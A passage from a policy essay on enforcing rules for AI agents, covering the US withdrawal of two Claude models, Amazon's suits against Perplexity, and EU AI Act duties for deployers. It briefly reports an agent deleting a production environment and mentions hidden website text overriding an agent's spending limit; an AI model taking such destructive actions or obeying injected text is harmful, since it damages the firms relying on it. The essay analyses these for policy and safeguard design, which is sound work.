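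This is only indirect evidence about policing, because Anthropic raised a price, and customers who paid enough could do everything with Claude that they had done before. But the case shows that a supplier can affect thousands of dispersed users within days. It also shows how little prevents them from leaving, and a criminal who has lost an account has more reason to leave than a hobbyist with a higher bill. Anthropic alone therefore doesn't meet Kraakman's condition about offenders' alternatives. A duty on all the large providers would come closer, and would also keep strict providers from losing customers to lax ones.

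### The withdrawal of two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Earlier that month, the White House had issued an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed the two models under export controls. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, called this the first time the government had enforced such controls on access to an AI model.

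The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality on that scale, so it shut the models down for everybody. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* adds that some of the employees who built and maintained the models were also foreign nationals. Users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

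The government had full reach in this case because it knew that Anthropic was the provider, could compel it under American law and could threaten a penalty that mattered. A single order stopped every agent that ran on the two models, including those whose deployers the government had never heard of. But the order also cut off American customers it was not aimed at. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' identities, the government could have excluded a smaller group.

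Deployers who lost the models could turn to others. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the same week, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. It also cites a test by Britain's AISI in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, while Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the piece doesn't claim that the Chinese models were as capable as Mythos. A firm using a model to book hotels could have switched the same day, though anyone who needed the best model probably had to wait.

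The legal basis for the order was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export-control agency itself had said that potential access to outputs that don't exist yet does not count as releasing them. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a rule, which removed a list entry that would have covered model weights. People also disagree about why the government acted. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions one theory that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and another that the order was part of a longer dispute over limits on the Pentagon's use of its models. The White House called the ban "a last resort", according to CEPA, a foreign policy research group.

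If a government can switch off a model without making clear why, customers have reason to avoid depending on it. Axios saw the order as a warning to foreign customers not to build their future on American AI. A firm in Porto that took the warning seriously might move to an open-weight model on its own machine, where no supplier could stop its agent. Authorities who use a control point often or unpredictably may therefore have less control later.

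The reviews that followed are still hard to assess from outside. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls them licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) points out that the government had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

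### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Counterparties can enforce their own rules by blocking an agent or suing the company behind it, and Amazon has done both. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued in November 2025.

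The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its assistant from shopping on Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). A week later, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August.

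The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the page the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's own browser then sends the request to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that this means a person. It considered the assistant a tool and the user the person who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

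The ruling shifts responsibility under this law from one software company to all its users. Ropes & Gray points out that the result might be different for an agent that visits websites from its supplier's servers. That gives suppliers a legal reason to have agents act through users' machines, even when the supplier still directs every step. The website could then pursue only the users under this law, even though the supplier could see and stop all the agents.

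But the ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that, if websites enforce such terms aggressively, people could face legal claims for not checking whether each site allowed agents. Amazon would presumably prefer not to sue its own customers.

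A website can still win against a software company under contract law. LinkedIn used the hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from its site, and lost in the same appeals court. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban against hiQ.

Amazon has now taken a similar route. On 10 September the appeals court refused to reconsider its decision (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law, which also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The dispute is now back in the district court, where Perplexity could still lose.

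Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September without waiting for a court to act, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse could shop. Amazon had complained that Muse did not identify itself, but evidently found a way to recognise at least some of the agent's visits. It also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

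Companies that enforce their own rules also protect their own interests. Amazon says Muse appears to capture customers' passwords, which Meta denies, but Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A customer may want an agent that ignores Amazon's recommendations. A small hotel with eighteen phantom reservations may have a stronger complaint than Amazon, but it has no legal department, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than it lost on the empty rooms.

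### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the EU and its member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks product safety, supervise most systems that other companies build on those models and monitor whether deployers meet their duties.

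Some companies develop both the model and the system built on it. The original Act gave the AI Office powers over such systems but did not clearly make it the only authority in charge. An amendment that EU governments approved in June 2026 makes the AI Office responsible for these systems, except in some cases where national authorities remain in charge.

If the travel firm subscribes to an agent from OpenAI that runs on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises both. If the firm buys a travel agent from a start-up that rents the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. The firm's employees might not notice any difference between the two products. A supplier could also move its agent from the AI Office's supervision to a national authority's by replacing its own model with a competitor's.

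This division suits a market in which a few companies supply complete products, because one office can build expertise on all of them. If agents come from hundreds of small software companies, authorities in 27 countries need people who understand agents. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments struggle to pay for such expertise, and that uncertainty over which authority is responsible could delay action. If an agent books the wrong month, for instance, the national authority may need the AI Office's help to find out whether the model or the software caused the mistake.

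The Act's maximum fines also make small deployers hard to deter. For most violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A recruitment agency with a turnover of €1.5 million might use an agent to screen job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency could be fined at most €45,000. With a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is €450. If the agency gained €20,000 by breaking the rules, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 44% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. For 10,000 such agencies, that would require more than 4,400 inspections a year.

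The lower limit is justified because it protects small firms from ruin after a single mistake, but it means authorities need other ways to influence these firms, such as ordering them to stop using an agent. By contrast, a model provider with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that offer models or AI systems there, and the AI Office can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Such a requirement could work on a model that customers rent, much as the American order did in June, but it would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that American export controls on such models can therefore work only at the right chokepoints.

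A government could enforce rules through hosts, since it can order a host in its own country to stop offering a particular model, but it could not do this to a host abroad. It could also enforce rules through banks and card companies, if they can recognise the agents.

Foreign developers are also hard to compel. The AI Act requires model providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, so that the authorities have someone to contact. But it exempts providers of free and open-source models unless the models pose "systemic risk". Chinese companies, which develop most of the leading open-weight models, can keep publishing them even if an American court orders them to stop.

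The US government has not seriously tried to control open-weight models. Its framework for advanced AI excludes them and relies on developers' cooperation, which makes it a poor tool for dealing with Chinese developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). New federal rules could also fail in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little legal room to regulate these models.

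If authorities cannot reach the developer or a host, they have to deal with each deployer separately, and the chance of catching any one of them may again be about 1%.

### How large suppliers influence their regulators

A large supplier is easy to find and can pay a fine, but it can also resist enforcement. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an outcome now called *regulatory capture*.

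The cost of the payment checks shows why concentration makes this more likely. If 10,000 deployers each have to spend $20,000 a year, the total is $200 million a year, but no deployer would spend more than $20,000 a year to defeat the rule, and each would prefer to leave the lobbying to the others. A single supplier bearing the whole $200 million could spend $50 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists and still come out far ahead if it won.

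Large companies may also support a rule because it hurts their smaller competitors more. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that mandatory licensing would amount to regulatory capture by the largest AI companies, according to *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. A licence that costs $5 million is a minor expense for OpenAI but could be more than a start-up can afford. The voluntary system Sacks preferred also risks capture, because as long as the government keeps the framework secret, outsiders can't check whether it favours some companies over others.

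Companies can also influence regulation less directly than by lobbying. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies have a large role in writing the technical standards for the AI Act, which could weaken the limits on agents. Regulators with few experts also depend on the companies for information. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which week of events the outside reviewers would examine.

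A supplier can also become too important to stop. If a regulator suspends the ten-person travel firm's agent, ten people have to book hotels themselves for a while. If it suspends a supplier that runs the agents of 10,000 firms, all of them lose their agents, including those that have done nothing wrong. The supplier knows the regulator will hesitate to do this, so the threat of suspension deters it less.

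The June order shows that a government will sometimes suspend models despite the disruption. However, the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, and most customers could presumably go back to an older one. Suspending every model of a leading provider would be much more disruptive. A regulator could make more believable threats if it had the power to impose smaller penalties, such as closing the service to new customers or withdrawing the agents' payment tool for a week.

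## Safety rules for deployers

An authority can act against the firm that deploys an agent only if the law gives that firm a duty. The argument for giving deployers duties is that they choose the agent's task, permissions and supervision, which a model provider cannot foresee.

Anthropic's vending machine experiments show how much an AI agent's performance can depend on its setting. In 2025, Claude lost money running a small shop in the company's offices. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better there. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Someone judging by the later results at Anthropic's offices would not have expected this, but whoever installed the machine at the newspaper could have capped its spending.

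### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's general definitions already cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose falls within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement. An agent designed to rank job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one designed only to book hotels would not.

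The provider states the intended purpose, but this is difficult for an agent that can do almost anything. The categories are unclear even for ordinary AI. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and advertising. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted such uses. Read literally, even the ten-person travel firm would be using a high-risk system if it books hotels with a general-purpose agent whose supplier has not excluded high-risk uses. The Commission published the draft in May for consultation, and even the final guidelines will not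 be binding.

A supplier that excludes high-risk uses may leave some small customers worse off. Suppose a recruitment agency with five employees sets up a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, although the supplier has ruled out its use in hiring. The agency has arguably changed the system's intended purpose, and under Article 25 it could then become the system's provider, with much heavier duties. The original supplier would normally have to help by providing documentation, information about known failures and technical access. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, releases suppliers from this duty if they clearly specified that their system should not become high-risk. The agency would then have to show that the system is safe, though it may have no way to examine it.

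People who run agents privately have no duties as deployers under the Act. Its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, as the German engineering association VDE points out. This exempts someone who lets OpenClaw manage a private inbox, even though they are a deployer in the ordinary sense.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override its output and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for many agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and undoing an action requires a safe state to return to. For example, a recruiter who stops an agent after it has sent 300 rejection letters can't recall them.

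Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before using such a system on them, and the deployer must tell applicants that the system helps to decide about them. The article makes no exception for small firms.

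Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which describes who could be harmed and what the deployer would do about it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The recruitment agency would probably not need one. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the narrow scope and the timing. Deployers make the assessment before first use and update it when circumstances change, but an agent's behaviour may change much more often than anyone revises the document.

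None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also exempts systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers replace their models every few months, so their products may soon lose this exemption if a new model counts as a significant change. A firm with its own copy of the software and a downloaded model could keep the same design, and therefore the exemption, for years.

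Until then, the travel firm must comply with the Act's prohibitions and some transparency rules, and take steps to help its employees understand AI. The Act originally required firms to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but the EU relaxed this duty, partly because of the burden on small companies.

### Whether deployers must carry out oversight measures

Under Article 14, a provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the second option leaves a gap, because "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". They read Article 26 as requiring a deployer to appoint competent people, observe the system and suspend it if a risk appears. On this reading, if the provider's instructions tell a recruitment agency to have a recruiter read every application the agent rejects,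 the agency could appoint a qualified recruiter and have her watch a dashboard instead.

The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, gives reasons to doubt this. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they follow the instructions. If the instructions require a recruiter to read rejected applications, an agency that skips this step is not following them. Paragraph 3 protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This suggests that the deployer must implement the measures but can choose how. Article 27 supports this reading. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the impact assessment must cover the oversight measures that the deployer has implemented in accordance with the instructions.

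However, the text does not settle the question. Paragraph 3 seems to be worded as if a duty already exists, but it does not create one, and a small firm could argue that an expensive measure is not "appropriate". Gardhouse and colleagues also claim, more cautiously, that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and the text supports this better than their stronger conclusion. If the instructions contain a specific measure, the deployer probably has to carry it out. If they only recommend suitable human supervision, the deployer has little to carry out, and the criticism holds. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on Article 26, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

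The answer could determine whether a small firm can use an agent at all. If the agency's agent rejects 300 applicants a day and a proper review takes four minutes, the reviews take 20 hours a day, or half the working time of the agency's five employees. A strict reading would also let a provider protect itself by writing demanding instructions that few customers can follow. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control over the risks.

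### Fixed costs and small firms

Suppose a rule requires every deployer to write a risk assessment, train a supervisor and set up record-keeping, at a fixed cost of €50,000 a year. That is 10% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in €500,000 and 0.01% for one that takes in €500 million.

Suppose a safety rule costs every deployer €50,000, and an agent saves each firm 4% of its revenue. A firm with revenue of €500 million saves €20 million and will hardly notice the cost of the rule. A firm with revenue of €500,000 saves only €20,000, so using an agent and complying would leave it €30,000 worse off than having no agent. Only firms with revenue above €1.25 million would gain from using an agent and obeying the rule.

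The small firm could give up its agent, or it could keep the agent and ignore the rule. If inspections are rare, the AI Act's maximum fine for a firm of this size, €15,000, would hardly deter it. A rule like this would therefore mostly drive out small firms that obey the law. Some might instead pay a large supplier, say, €5,000 a year for a product that includes the records and a review screen. They would still be deployers, but the rule would have made them switch from self-hosting to a large supplier.

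Exempting small firms avoids these costs but leaves many deployers without rules. Suppose 9,000 firms have revenue of €500,000 each, 100 firms have revenue of €500 million each, and agent activity is proportional to revenue. An exemption for the small firms would cover 99% of deployers but only 8% of agent activity. If the small firms' agents cause harm five times as often per action, perhaps because nobody there checks them, they would cause 31% of the harm. The real ratio could be higher or lower than five, and it is harder to measure if exempt firms keep no records.

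Colorado adopted an exemption for small deployers and then dropped it. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks and carry out impact assessments, with an exemption for small businesses. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the change followed concerns about overregulation and that the new law drops the impact assessments. The new law concentrates on notices to consumers, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that it has no exemption for small deployers.

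Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado therefore replaced expensive duties for larger deployers with lighter duties for all of them. Notices and reviews suit small firms better because much of the cost depends on how many decisions a firm makes, while a risk management programme may cost nearly as much for ten decisions as for ten thousand. But a notice only tells an applicant that software was involved, which doesn't make the software safer. The law would also probably not cover an agent that books the wrong hotel.

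### Four ways to design the rules

A firm's size is also a poor guide to what its agents can do, since two people can run thousands of them. Lawmakers could instead base a deployer's duties on its agents' permissions, or require other companies to do more of the safety work.

| Design | What it needs with many deployers | What it needs with few deployers | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
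| Duties that rise with the agent's permissions | Software that tells owners which duties apply to them | An up-to-date list of permissions for thousands of agents | Firms whose agents are useful because of their broad access |
| Safe defaults in agent software | Owners who keep the defaults and install updates | Checks on large firms that write or reconfigure their own software | Volunteer developers, and users who dislike interruptions |
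| Duties on suppliers | A few suppliers that most deployers rely on | Regulators with enough expertise to check the suppliers' work | Suppliers, especially small ones |
| Limits set by counterparties | Banks and websites that apply limits to every customer | Counterparties strong enough to refuse a large deployer | Companies whose agents the websites turn away |

**A deployer's duties could increase with its agent's permissions.** A firm whose agent can only read prices might have no duties, while one whose agent can spend money would have to set a cap and keep records. Spain's data protection authority recommended a similar approach, the "rule of 2", in February 2026, according to adamleonsmith's blog post *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of these things: read untrusted material, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect people.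 The travel firm's agent does all three if it reads hotel websites, holds guests' passport details and makes bookings. The firm could have an employee approve each booking, or withhold the passport details from the agent and enter them by hand.

Limiting an agent's permissions costs a small firm little, and the rule applies to large firms too. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a production environment, meaning software in actual use. Kiro could not have done this without permission to delete the environment.

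But permissions do not always reflect the harm an agent can do. The recruitment agency's agent may only be able to write a score in a spreadsheet, yet that score can decide who gets an interview. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers this case better, so a rule based on permissions would have to supplement that list rather than replace it.

**Safe defaults.** The maker of agent software could ship it with narrow permissions and require approval before it does anything consequential. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* recommends giving an agent only the credentials it needs and requiring human approval for actions that could affect someone's money, job or rights. These limits work best when they are enforced outside the model. The research paper *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this approach "privilege minimization". For example, the travel firm's payment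 tool could refuse amounts over €2,000, so that the limit holds even if hidden text on a website overrides the model's instruction not to spend more.

Better defaults can cost very little per deployer. If they cost €1 million to develop and 100,000 people install the software, that is €10 each. But owners can change the settings, and somebody who has to approve forty actions a day may soon stop reading the requests. At least one popular program, OpenClaw 2.0, has not fully adopted better defaults, as it shipped with one of its main new protections turned off.

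The EU would also have trouble deciding who must follow the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to sign agreements with their component suppliers, but exempts suppliers who publish free, open-source tools. A volunteer who publishes an add-on would reasonably object to having the same duties as Microsoft, even though thousands of agents might use the add-on.

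**Duties on suppliers.** Some protections are cheaper or more reliable when a supplier provides them for everyone. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which its developer can do better than each company that builds on the model. If 10,000 deployers each spend €50,000 on the same precaution, they spend €500 million in total. A supplier might take that precaution once for €5 million and charge each deployer €500 more.

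The supplier can't tell whether a booking was right, so it can replace only some of the deployer's precautions. It could offer logs, spending caps and a stop button, and the deployer would decide how to use them. Deployers also need better information from suppliers. A bank assessing its lending agent depends on what the agent's maker discloses, and the maker depends on the model provider. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act requires model providers to disclose enough detail for such assessments.

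Recent laws in California and New York put their main duties on large AI developers, which spares small companies the cost of compliance. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that these laws may miss dangerous agents that smaller companies develop or deploy. A law that covered every supplier would avoid this gap, but it could force small suppliers out and leave the market more concentrated. Neither approach would help much with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

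**Limits set by counterparties.** The travel firm's bank could cap payments at €2,000 a day unless an employee confirms them by phone. The cap would work whatever model the agent runs on, even if the bank didn't know an agent was paying, so it could restrain self-hosted agents that no supplier can stop. It would not help the recruitment agency's applicants, who can't set conditions for the agency's software.

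Limits on access to websites are more contentious, because a website can use them to exclude competitors. In June 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, was drafting a bill on agents. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says the draft addresses the privacy of users' data and whether companies such as Meta and Google can "throttle" other companies' agents. According to a legislative aide, the bill could protect someone who wants an outside agent to buy products on Facebook Marketplace. It would apparently mainly affect large platforms, rather than the people and firms that deploy agents.

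A law like this would limit how counterparties can control agents. It would have to let a website refuse an agent for being unsafe but not for competing with the website's own agent. These reasons can be hard to separate, as Amazon's mixed reasons for blocking Meta's agent Muse showed.
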